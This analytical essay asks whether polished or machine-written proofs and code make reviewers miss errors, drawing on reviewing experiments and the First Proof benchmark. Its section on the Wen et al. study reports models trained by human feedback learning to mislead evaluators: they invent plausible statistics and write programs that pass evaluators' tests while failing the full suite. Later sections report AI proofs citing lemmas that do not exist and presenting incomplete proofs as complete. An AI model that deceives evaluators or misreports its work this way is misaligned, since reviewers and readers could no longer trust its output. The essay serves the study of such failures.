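In *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), the number theorist Alex Kontorovich imagines an AI system that writes 100 research papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not use it, even though the published literature may well have a higher error rate, because readers of human papers can judge reliability from the quality of the exposition, the handling of special cases, and whether the claims are plausible given what they know. When 100 papers come from a single source, he argues, these signs don't distinguish one from another, so readers have to treat them all with equal suspicion. He quotes his colleague Kevin Buzzard, who feels much less inclined to read a paper properly if nobody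 believed what it says when it was written.

Kontorovich's argument is convincing about authorship and exposition, which would be the same for all 100 papers, but less so about plausibility. An expert who reads that some quantity is always smaller than ten, and remembers a case where it was twelve, will suspect that paper and not the other 99. The writer's fluency doesn't affect this cue, and referees appear to use it often.

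### Natural and artificial friction

The smell of a paper helps a reader decide how far to trust it. Tao is concerned with the finer cues inside a proof that separate its hard steps from its easy ones. When people write a proof, the parts they found hard usually show signs of the difficulty, which he calls natural friction. The author may apologise for what is coming, prove a lemma with unusual care, change the notation, or leave a paragraph that she has obviously rewritten several times. These signs help readers see where to slow down. Tao also considers them one of the main ways a field passes on knowledge that nobody writes down.

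Artificial friction is everything else that makes a text hard to read, such as typos, awkward phrasing and poor organisation. It comes from the writing rather than the mathematics, and readers would be glad to lose it. Tao fears that an AI system that polishes a proof, or writes one from scratch, removes both kinds of friction together. It presents routine and difficult steps as equally easy to digest, and the result is "easy to read and hard to learn from".

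Tao's example is a page from a 1991 paper by the mathematician Jean Bourgain, whose papers he found very hard. He reproduces the page with the notes he made on it when he was much younger and, by his own account, very frustrated. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and eventually he sought them out.

The story supports what Tao says about learning. It is weaker evidence that friction helps readers find errors, because Bourgain's page wasn't wrong and Tao wasn't looking for mistakes in it. It also doesn't show that the friction itself taught him. He might have learned the same things faster from a clearer paper that explained where the difficulties lay. Tao offers no measurements of either effect.

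### Cues in code

Code reviewers have similar cues. The colleague who reviewed the delivery charge at the online shop knew who had written the change, how much she had worked on that part of the program, and whether her recent changes had caused problems. A reviewer can reasonably look quickly at a one-line correction from someone who has maintained the function for years, but should spend longer on a new colleague's first change to the payment code.

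The program's text also contains cues. Klowden and Tao borrowed their metaphor from software engineering, where a "code smell" is a visible sign of a possible deeper problem. A reviewer who sees a 300-line function, or the same calculation pasted in three places, has reason to suspect that the author lost track of something, even though the code may work perfectly.

Ray and colleagues (2016) used a statistical language model to estimate how predictable each piece of code was from the code around it. Lines that contained bugs were on average less predictable than other lines, and became more predictable once programmers had fixed them. So a reviewer who stops at a line because it is written in an unusual way may have good reason to check it, though many unusual lines are correct.

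The result concerns code that people wrote, and it may not carry over to AI-generated code. Kontorovich explains that a large language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next word or symbol, and the system around it picks from the likelier ones. Code produced this way is mostly predictable, including its mistakes, so a buggy line could look as natural as the lines around it. But the model may spread its probabilities more widely where it goes wrong, and then its bugs would still stand out a little. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the 2016 comparison on bugs in AI-generated code.

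The author's track record also becomes less informative. When a programmer with ten years' experience of the payment code submits a change that an AI system wrote, her colleague can't tell from her name on the pull request whether she thought through every line or hardly glanced at the change.

### Forty steps and one error

An invented example shows how much cues could matter. Suppose a proof has 40 steps and one of them is wrong. The reader has time to check ten steps closely, and she always recognises the error if she checks the step that contains it. Eight steps show signs that the author found them hard. She checks these first, then picks two of the other 32 at random.

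Let p be the probability that the error is in one of the eight marked steps. If it is, she finds it. If it isn't, she has two chances in 32. Her overall probability of finding the error is therefore

$$p + (1-p)\cdot\frac{2}{32}.$$

If 80 per cent of errors lie in marked steps, the reader's chance of finding the error is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.0625, or about 81 per cent. Now suppose somebody polishes the proof until no marks remain. The reader then has to choose all ten steps at random, and she finds the error 25 per cent of the time. To get back to 81 per cent, she would need to check 32 or 33 of the 40 steps, more than three times as many as before, although the mathematics is the same.

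The marks can also stay where they are and lose their value:

| Errors that lie in the eight marked steps | Chance that the reader finds the error |
|---|---|
| 80% | 81% |
| 50% | 53% |
| 20% (errors spread evenly) | 25% |
| 5% | 11% |

If errors are spread evenly over all 40 steps, the marked steps contain a fifth of them, and the marks don't help the reader find them. If the marked steps contain only 5 per cent of the errors, she would be better off ignoring the marks, because she spends eight of her ten checks on those steps.

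AI-generated proofs could cause trouble in both ways. Polish can hide the marks, which lowers the reader's chance of finding the error from 81 to 25 per cent. An AI system can also reproduce the marks without the difficulty that used to cause them. Having learned from human papers, it may write an unusually careful lemma where human authors tend to write one, then make a mistake in a line that a competent person could hardly get wrong. Experienced readers pass over such lines because doing so has nearly always been safe in human work. The reader would then have an 11 per cent chance of finding the error while believing that she had checked the dangerous part. How realistic these numbers are depends on where AI errors actually occur, which needs to be measured.

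### Was friction ever a good guide?

Most of what makes papers hard to follow probably has nothing to do with where the errors are. Tao lists a change of notation as one example of natural friction, but as far as anyone has reported, the shifting notation in the Kepler papers only made the referees' job harder. A reader who comes across a clumsy paragraph often can't tell whether the author struggled with the mathematics or with English.

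Awkward writing can also make readers reject sound work, so polish can help a valid proof get the acceptance it deserves. Weber and the Loughborough researchers both used an argument that education researchers had earlier presented as the only valid proof in a set of four. One of Weber's eight participants judged it invalid because its first three lines were awkward. At Loughborough, five of the 12 mathematicians rejected it, including at least one whose main complaint was that its parts were in the wrong order.

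A further difficulty is that authors leave friction where they noticed a problem. Errors also occur where they noticed none. Greiffenhagen points out that a significant error may be hiding in precisely the routine steps that authors leave out. An author who writes "it is easy to see that" has left no trace of a struggle, because there wasn't one. (Experienced readers may learn to distrust the phrase itself, as the mathematician at Loughborough distrusted "By the properties of e".)

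These objections show that friction is a noisy cue, but a noisy cue can still be useful. In the invented proof, marks help whenever the marked steps contain more than a fifth of the errors. If they contain only half, the reader finds the error 53 per cent of the time, twice as often as without marks. To dismiss friction altogether, a critic would have to show that authors make errors about as often in the steps they find easy as in those they find hard.

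The one significant error exposed by formalising the Kepler proof was in the hardest estimate, where signs of difficulty ought to have led a reader to check carefully, though there were also hundreds of small errors. A single proof can't settle whether errors tend to lie where authors show difficulty, and none of the studies of mathematicians' reading compared the two.

Specialists may not need the author's cues about where to check. A referee who knows why every previous attempt on a problem failed will turn to the step where the new proof has to overcome that obstacle, however smoothly it is written. One of Weber's participants, an analyst, said that in his own field he had a good sense of what would work and could tell whether the flow of an argument was right, but in a field he didn't understand, he had to check every step. Another said that in an unfamiliar field he would probably just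 believe a proof, at least if it was in print. Readers outside their own field have the least knowledge to rely on, so removing cues from the text hurts them most.

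## Does polished or machine-written work make reviewers miss errors?

The most direct test would give two groups of reviewers the same work with the same errors, polish one group's copy, and count the errors each group finds. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, ran a similar experiment, but with a business proposal instead of a proof or a program. Other researchers changed what reviewers believed about the author, how a model was trained, or the font, so their results are less direct evidence.

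### An office proposal with two planted flaws

Atlassian's researchers wrote a proposal for a self-help website to reduce the number of support tickets that employees send to their IT department. They deliberately included two flaws. The proposal had no plan for getting employees to visit the site, and it measured success by site traffic instead of by the drop in tickets. The researchers recruited 950 full-time office workers, discarded suspicious responses, and analysed the remaining 903. They randomly gave each person a rough version of the proposal, an AI-polished version, or the polished version marked "Status: Early Draft".

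Readers of the polished version without the label were 22 per cent less likely to flag the first flaw than readers of the rough one, and 15 per cent less likely to flag the second. They were 18 per cent less willing to give feedback and 2.5 times as likely to rate the draft as highly finalised. Atlassian reports that the label almost entirely removed the effect. The share of readers who thought the draft highly finalised fell from 37 to 21 per cent with the label, and willingness to criticise returned to its level for the rough version.

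Atlassian does not publish the underlying detection rates or any significance tests, so the main result is hard to judge. If half the readers of the rough draft found the first flaw, 39 per cent of the other group did. With about 300 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. But if only 10 per cent of the rough draft's readers found it, about 8 per cent of the other group did, a gap that chance could easily produce.

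The polish also added formatting and replaced plain words with business language. Reviewers read the result 31 per cent more slowly and spent 62 per cent more time on it. Slower reading alone doesn't account for all the extra time, so the polished version must also have been 12 to 24 per cent longer, depending on what "slower" means, unless the reviewers spent the rest of the time writing their answers. This text therefore differs from the kind Tao worries about, which is easy to read and hides its difficulties. The reviewers took longer and still flagged less. Perhaps the extra words hid the hole in the plan, and a shorter polished version would have done no harm.

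Reviewers may also have noticed the flaws without mentioning them. They answered in their own words and a language model then coded the answers, so any flaw they didn't mention would have counted as missed. A reviewer who thinks a colleague's document is nearly finished may well hold back a criticism she would have made of rough notes.

The result for the label supports this second explanation. The label didn't change the proposal's wording, so anything the wording had hidden was still hidden. The label also came with an explicit request for feedback, so its separate effect is unknown. But if the two together did bring detection back to nearly the level of the rough draft, most of these reviewers could find the flaws in polished text once prompted to look, or to speak up. Polish would then have mostly changed how they approached the document, and removed little information they needed.

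Managers and people aged 46 or over found the flaws about equally often with and without polish, while entry-level workers and those under 30 found them far less often in polished work. This fits the idea that reviewers who know a subject well depend less on cues in the text, although age and rank are crude measures of knowledge. Atlassian describes the older groups as largely immune, but each subgroup is a fraction of 300 people, so a modest effect among managers could have gone unnoticed.

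Atlassian has a commercial interest in how people write and share documents, and it recommends that they keep polishing their drafts and add a label. But it also wants its customers to use AI, so it gains little from announcing that AI polish makes reviewers less useful. The missing detection rates are a bigger problem than Atlassian's commercial interest.

### Being told that a machine wrote it

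Readers also use what they know about the author. Researchers can test this by keeping a program the same and changing only what reviewers believe about its origin.

In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang, Chen and colleagues gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java programs that contained code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The researchers had worded their requests to get typical mistakes from Copilot, and the programs contained twelve bugs in all. In a zoo management program, for instance, the code that creates a lion gave it feathers. The researchers told half the participants at the start that Copilot had written the code, and told the other half nothing about its origin. Everyone had 20 minutes per program to find and fix the bugs.

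The informed group fixed 58 per cent of the bugs and the uninformed group 45 per cent. The informed participants did better on eight of the twelve bugs and worse on one. They also reported more effort, and the eye tracker recorded longer total fixation on the screen (254 seconds per task against 207). Afterwards, 11 of the 14 uninformed participants said they had not realised that a language model wrote the code.

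In interviews, 11 of the 28 participants praised the code's style and readability, and some rated it above human work. Others were baffled by the bugs. Copilot had solved one problem by writing the sample answers directly into the program, and one participant recalled looking for a special meaning in the numbers before concluding that there wasn't one. Several said that people make mistakes in the details while Copilot makes them in the overall logic, and one said they would therefore check the logic more closely in code from a language model. Reviewers who know the code's source may therefore have a better idea of where to look for errors, as well as a reason to be careful.

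The difference in bugs fixed was barely statistically significant (p = 0.042), and it was one of many comparisons in a small sample. Participants could use Copilot while they worked, and the informed group used it nearly twice as often, so they may have fixed more bugs simply because they had more help. The difference in Copilot use could also be due to chance. Because all the code they had to repair came from Copilot, the experiment can't show whether people catch fewer errors in AI-generated code than in human code.

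A much larger experiment found no benefit from a label. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano, Hellendoorn and Bacchelli (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of code changes and accept or reject a revision proposed in response to a review comment. Platforms such as GitHub let reviewers accept such a revision with a single action. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the label attributed the revision to a person or an AI system, and they accounted for whether the revision was correct.

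Reviewers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Singh and colleagues found no statistical support for an effect of the label on reviewers' decisions, and no sign that it mattered more for complex code than for simple code. Labels may still have an effect, because an experiment with about 190 people per label would miss a true difference of ten percentage points roughly half the time if acceptance rates are near 50 per cent. There are fewer data on the most important outcome, acceptance of wrong revisions, because only decisions about wrong revisions can measure it.

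Two earlier experiments, done before language models wrote much code, tested how labels affect reviews of patches from automatic repair tools. Tang and colleagues recount that in the first, reviewers' eyes moved over a patch differently depending on whether its label named a person or a machine, even though machines had written every patch. In the second, 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-made. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) compare this second experiment with the two newer ones and call the evidence on labels mixed. However, most of the practitioners in their own survey say they initially trust AI-authored changes less than human ones.

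The difference in tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Tang's participants knew that their job was to find and fix mistakes, and they could tell from the label what kind to expect. The reviewers in the larger experiment only had to accept or reject a suggestion, and a reviewer who plans only to glance at something may do so no matter who wrote it. By 2026, some of them may also have doubted that a revision labelled "human" was written without AI. These explanations are guesses. Testing them would require an experiment with both tasks and both labels.

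The result about complexity is easier to interpret, and it counts against the idea that difficulty alone makes reviewers careful. Reviewers had good reason to slow down when the code was complex, but they accepted more wrong revisions. Some may have slowed down and still failed, because errors in complex code are harder to find. Either way, difficulty spread throughout the code seems to have hurt more than it helped. The friction Tao values is confined to a few places, where it can show a reader which part to check.

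### When training removes the errors people look for

The best experimental evidence that a model can stop showing visible signs of error while making just as many errors comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers then adjust the first model so that the second scores its answers higher. If the judges tend to approve answers that merely look right, the training rewards those answers too.

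Wen and colleagues trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They sampled 250 questions for each task and asked people to judge answers the models gave before and after RLHF, without saying which was which. The 35 evaluators of the question-answering model, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. The ten evaluators of the programs, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

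For the passages, the researchers tried two sources of human judgements: careful evaluations of answers to this kind of question, and general preferences from a public website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train on. Their evaluators in a pilot study had written two or three simple tests, so the researchers imitated this by rewarding the model if its program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

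RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people approved:

| Task and source of the training signal | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful task-specific judgements | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The researchers calculated these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase doesn't come from a different mix of questions. The evaluators were also no less diligent after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on the passages in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

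The evaluators' explanations show how RLHF changed the model's wrong answers. Before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending option A and end by defending option B, which revealed the error. Afterwards, the arguments were consistent, and any evidence the model invented was relevant and plausible, such as precise statistics. When checking programs, evaluators liked to look first for code that would fail in an unusual case, such as code that tries to read an item beyond the end of a list. The retrained model made fewer errors of that kind. Its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while many from the earlier model failed the first one. In one case, the retrained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 27 per cent of the full set, while the earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58 per cent of the full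 set.

The misleading programs, however, were less readable than before training, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. This pushed evaluators away from reading the code and towards the simple tests that the model had learned to pass. Training had removed the easily spotted errors and left the others, which made the arguments in the passages smoother but the programs messier. The experiment therefore supports the part of the hypothesis about cues but provides little evidence about presentation. It also suggests that a reviewer who had learned to distrust smooth writing would still have been fooled by the programs.

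The result for programs is partly a product of the test's design, because the researchers trained the model to pass the kind of check they expected evaluators to use. The question-answering results don't have this weakness, and they were at least as large. In both tests, evaluators had only minutes, while a referee can spend a week on one lemma. The models were also small, and developers have long since replaced them.

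Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether answers were correct. Those models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Developers can train models this way on programs with thorough tests and on formal proofs. Informal proofs have no equally reliable automatic check, so a developer who trains a model on readers' verdicts about them runs a greater risk of teaching it to mislead readers.

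*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later extended part of this result. It measured empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). After RLHF, the share of responses that evaluators gave a perfect rating rose to more than 80 per cent, and all four kinds of misleading language became more common in a test set about marketplaces. But *Machine Bullshit* did not repeat the measurement of how many wrong answers people approve, which is the one that matters for reviewers.

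### Does hard-to-read text make people think harder?

The worry about polish resembles an older finding in psychology that "fluency", the ease with which people take in information, can affect judgement in ways it shouldn't. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". People were slightly more likely to call a statement true when its colour stood out clearly from the background.

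In *Overcoming Intuition* (2007), Adam Alter and three colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but then the pair would cost $1.20. The right answer is five cents. When the puzzles were in clear type, 90 per cent of the students got at least one wrong, compared with 35 per cent when they were in small, pale grey italics. Alter and his colleagues concluded that the effort of reading had prompted the students to think more analytically.

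In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (2015), Andrew Meyer, Shane Frederick and colleagues combined the original experiment on hard-to-read fonts with 16 attempts to replicate it. They found no effect on the number of correct answers. People took slightly longer over the hard-to-read versions but did no better, at any level of ability or in any setting the researchers examined. So this effect doesn't give us a simple explanation of why reviewers miss errors in polished work, or a simple way to fix the problem.

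Evidence is also weak for the related claim that people remember material better when it is harder to read. Connor Diemand-Yauman and colleagues reported this benefit in the laboratory and in school classrooms in 2011, but a 2018 meta-analysis of experiments with educational texts found no overall effect on learning.

These failures are evidence against the popular idea that any obstacle makes readers more careful. They are consistent with the Atlassian result, where reviewers spent longer on the polished proposal but flagged fewer flaws. They also suggest that people shouldn't deliberately add typos to AI-generated work.

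The replications matter less for Tao's version. In his terms, a pale grey font is artificial friction, because it makes every word equally hard to read and gives no information about which line of a puzzle is the trap. An unusually careful lemma in an otherwise brisk paper does give such information, and a reader could use it even if difficulty in general has no effect on how well people think. The replications don't show that readers do use it, and they remove the support that psychology might have seemed to give Tao's claim.

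### Testing mathematicians

None of these experiments asked mathematicians to find errors in polished proofs. The closest controlled evidence is about authorship. In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Matthew Inglis and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos showed arguments to students and research mathematicians, sometimes with an expert author's name and sometimes without. In some cases, both groups found the same argument more persuasive when it carried the name. Inglis and Mejía-Ramos proposed that a name has this effect only when the reader is already unsure about the argument.

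A referee who can't quite follow a step is in that position, so mathematicians do seem to use a proof's authorship as a cue when it could make a difference. An AI-generated proof without a known author lacks that cue, and one under a respected mathematician's name may be trusted more than it should be. But the experiment measured how persuaded people felt, not how many errors they missed.

It is hard to predict how polish affects mathematicians from how it affected Atlassian's office workers. Any sensible colleague might ask about the flaws in the proposal, while an error in a proof may be visible only to someone who reconstructs the step. Mathematicians also expect to look for gaps, so they may not need an invitation to criticise. The mathematicians at Loughborough all caught the false line they were shown, but they had nine lines to read and a referee may have 60 pages.

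A useful experiment would start with long proofs that contain known errors, perhaps from papers whose authors later published corrections. One group of mathematicians would read the original text, and a second would read an AI-polished version with the same errors. A third group would read a version that also has the errors and clean prose, but keeps the author's warnings, careful lemmas and other signs of difficulty. If those signs help reviewers, the third group should find about as many errors as the first, and more than the second. If all three groups do equally well, the readers were relying on their own knowledge of the subject. Each group would need both specialists and outsiders, and a time limit too short for anyone to check every line.

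## How often are machine-written proofs wrong, and where are the errors?

How much harm polished writing can do depends on how many errors machine-written proofs contain and whether those errors are in the steps readers choose to check. The best evidence on both comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems whose solutions the mathematicians have found but not yet published. So the systems can't look up the answers, and the mathematicians know what a correct solution looks like.

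### From an informal trial to refereed tests

*First Proof* (2026) describes a project that eleven mathematicians started in February 2026 with ten lemmas from their own unpublished papers. The project tested only the last stage of research, after the question and concepts have been chosen. Anyone could try the problems for a week before the answers were released. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that five of OpenAI's ten proofs appeared correct, as did six of Google DeepMind's, though experts disagreed about one of the six.

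The organisers did not grade these entries or control how the companies produced them. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* acknowledges that for some problems the company presented the best of a few attempts, chosen by human judgment. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Scientific American that the models had solved perhaps eight of the ten problems between them, but had also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

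For the second batch, the organisers ran every system themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report giving four systems ten new problems, 24 hours and no human help. Each problem had a known proof of at most eight pages. Several public models had already failed on all ten in preliminary tests, so the problems were relatively hard for AI systems of the time.

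Thirty specialists met at Harvard in June to referee the results. Two or three refereed each solution, without being told which system had produced it. They could call a solution essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. When a proof contained a mistake, the editors asked referees whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the correction themselves. If so, the revisions were minor. A correct proof needed minor revisions at most, however badly it was written. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

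| System | Main underlying model | Solutions submitted | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 9 | 6 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 1 |

For seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a solution that passed. But only 17 of the 39 solutions passed, and only five of those were essentially flawless. All the systems except ChatGPT were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to draft and check a proof. (Tao was one of the UCLA harness's principal investigators.) Technical faults left ProofCouncil without an answer to one problem and disrupted some of Momus's runs, so those two may be able to do better than the table shows.

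The third batch, in October, used newer models and problems with known proofs of up to 12 pages. Referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an unanswered problem scored zero. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, answering raises a system's expected score only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil gave passing answers to nine problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to seven, an academic harness called MerLean to four, Anthropic's Siege to three, and Humanize, the only system built on a model that anyone can download, to none. Siege declined to answer five of the problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), so it was right on three of the five it attempted.

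The best systems therefore still got between one and three answers in ten wrong. These figures are rough. If the ten problems were a random sample, nine passes would be consistent with a long-run success rate from about 56 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. *From Solvers to Research* also warns against pooling the two batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

First Proof (2026) reported that at least one system had solved each problem in the third batch. Presentation had improved less. Referees found the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions, and a third of ProofCouncil's responses got negative average scores for exposition.

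### What the referees found wrong

Scientific American described two problems that make AI-generated proofs hard to judge. The models cite published results as if they were stronger than they are, and crucial mistakes are buried in tedious calculations. The referees of the second batch found several striking examples of overstated citations.

Problem 4 asked for a proof about how far a map can stretch areas when it sends one four-dimensional box onto another. ChatGPT's solution stated a theorem, which it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, and deduced the answer from it in a few lines. The theorem was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove, and Guth's paper contains nothing like it.

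On Problem 3, ChatGPT and the UCLA harness each relied on two lemmas that they attributed to published papers, but the referees could not find these lemmas in the papers. The referees constructed a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas and noted that even a slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would prove a form of a conjecture that is still open.

ChatGPT made a subtler error in Problem 5, which asks whether an equation with random noise can have more than one long-run statistical equilibrium. It used a known result that guarantees a certain property for almost every starting state, but stated it as if it held for every one. The proof needed the property to hold for every starting state, so this left a gap.

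Other mistakes are obvious to a specialist. Momus began its solution to Problem 4 with two false inequalities. Enlarging both boxes by a factor of c in every direction multiplies the left side of each inequality by c⁴ and the right side by c⁵, so neither can hold at every scale, which takes a minute to check. In Problem 10, Momus invented a definition of the property it had to prove, and cited a paper from before anyone had defined that property in the setting of the problem. After the first batch, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, had said of such mistakes, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!"

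Referees also objected to missing or wrong citations in more than half of the solutions. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a recent paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. ProofCouncil followed his paper line by line in places and even kept his labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite him. In a human submission, this failure to give credit would probably have led to immediate rejection. Missing citations also slow down checking, because a referee who doesn't know that a proof adapts a published one has to check all of it instead of concentrating on what has changed.

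Not all of the failed solutions were misleading. ProofCouncil's text on Problem 4 states that it does not prove the main result, and the UCLA harness's text on Problem 5 states that its proof has a gap. Reading such a solution wastes some time but doesn't leave the reader believing a false proof. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5, by contrast, is presented as complete and unconditional. Its prompt had told it not to return until it had a complete proof, which may have discouraged it from reporting failure, but nobody tested whether a different prompt would have changed the result.

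Referees can miss mistakes or disagree about how serious the mistakes are. For example, referees debated whether one of ProofCouncil's solutions deserved rejection or major revisions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the second batch to test automatic proof checkers and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed.

### One wrong sign among 722 manuscripts

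First Proof tests a few dozen solutions at a time, and experts read all of them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, far more than experts could read. They covered 372 problems and were written by a model that OpenAI had not yet made public. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on it.

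OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and a fix to an outdated citation among the changes. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems with the manuscripts in an internal audit, but Infobae says outside experts found the error that led to the withdrawals.

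About 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs. For those, readers mainly have to check whether the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. The withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean proofs, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

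### Why three withdrawals tell us little

Three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4 per cent, were withdrawn within a day, but the share with errors is probably higher. A manuscript is withdrawn only after somebody reads it, notices an error, concludes that it can't be repaired and persuades the company to act. Hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the manuscripts in a day.

If the manuscripts divide in the same way as the main results, about 420 of them had no Lean proof. If readers and auditors had found every fatal error among these by the time of the withdrawals, three manuscripts were fatally flawed, or 0.7 per cent. If they had found only a tenth of the fatally flawed manuscripts, there were 30, or about 7 per cent. The number of withdrawals is the same in both cases, so it gives only a minimum for the number of fatally flawed manuscripts.

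The withdrawals also omit errors that OpenAI repaired. Infobae, citing an article in The Conversation, reports that some of the corrected manuscripts had contained faults that invalidated their conclusions. The three withdrawals came from a single mistake, so they count as one error in measuring how often the model goes wrong, though all three manuscripts were unusable for anyone who wanted to rely on them.

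Experts don't choose which manuscripts to read at random. Infobae reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and found only seven relevant. Manuscripts on famous problems will attract many readers, but an error in an obscure one may remain for years.

### The attempts that nobody sees

International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company judged significant. OpenAI says the model failed to solve thousands of them. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

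The number of wrong proofs a model produces matters even to a reader who only cares whether the published proofs are right. In an invented example, a model produces 400 correct proofs, and the company's checks accept all of them, along with one in every hundred wrong proofs. If the model also produced 400 wrong proofs, four of them get published, and about 1 per cent of the published proofs are wrong. If it produced 3,600 wrong proofs, 36 get published, and the share rises to about 8 per cent. The checks are equally good in both cases, and a reader who sees only the published proofs can't tell which case applies.

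How the model fails would also matter. If it usually admits that it is stuck, the company has few wrong proofs to catch. According to thezvi, the prompt told the model to resolve each problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open", which may have made such admissions rarer. First Proof, by contrast, gives each system a single attempt and publishes everything it submits, so readers know how many failures there were for each success.

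The same reservation applies to encouraging reports from individual fields. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and related tools to work on open problems in Banach space theory, a branch of analysis. Many of the proofs the model presented as complete passed their checks, although they had to fix some minor mistakes. Both know the subject and took responsibility for the mathematics, but they also chose which outputs were worth checking, so their success rate would depend on their judgement as well as on the model.

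### How often are people wrong?

There is no good error rate for human mathematicians to compare these numbers with. Klowden and Tao remark that published mistakes are common, and Kontorovich suggests that more than one paper in a hundred may well be wrong, but both are impressions. Published corrections are no better a measure than OpenAI's withdrawals, because both leave out errors that nobody has found.

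Formalisation checks proofs more thoroughly, but mathematicians choose which proofs to formalise, so we can't estimate the error rate of ordinary papers from a couple of famous cases such as the Kepler proof and Scholze's. A proper baseline would require specialists to reread a random sample of published proofs line by line, and no such survey appears to exist.

First Proof doesn't supply a human baseline either, even though people had solved every problem. The organisers asked the human authors for complete proofs, sent each proof to an expert referee and let some authors revise theirs before the test. The AI systems got no referee's report and no second attempt. The human authors also took as long as they needed, from a few hours for Problem 7 to four or five months for Problem 6, and weren't asked to submit whatever they had after a day.

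The fairest comparison is probably between first drafts. Mathematicians write plenty of wrong proofs, but they or their colleagues catch most of the mistakes, and the drafts are discarded. So a 30 per cent failure rate in the third batch doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra is less reliable than a mathematician with the same problem and deadline. But readers have to check its proofs more than they would a published paper, which the author and colleagues have usually checked already.

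### Are the errors in the hard steps?

In the second batch, the contributors described the difficulties of each problem before the systems attempted it, so the errors can be compared with what they described. Jonathan Mattingly, one of those who set Problem 5, wrote that an irregular term in the equation defeats the usual methods of proving that there is only one equilibrium. ChatGPT correctly proved that an equilibrium exists, which is fairly easy, but made an error in proving that it is unique. The contributors of Problem 8 expected an AI system to find the right construction more often than it could prove that the construction worked. ProofCouncil found a plausible construction, but for a property it needed, it cited one source that covered only a special case and another that was irrelevant. The referees thought the property probably held but would take substantial work to prove.

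Excluding Momus, the systems produced 13 failed solutions. Judging by the editors' summaries, at least seven of these break down at a central step where the text gives a citation or "standard arguments" instead of a proof. So the errors in this sample tend to lie where a human author would have struggled.

That is partly inevitable, because a system that can't find the key idea of a hard problem will fail at the step that needs it, and the referees will report that failure first. The sample is less informative about small slips in otherwise sound proofs. OpenAI's sign error might have occurred in any line of a calculation, and a person could easily have made it too.

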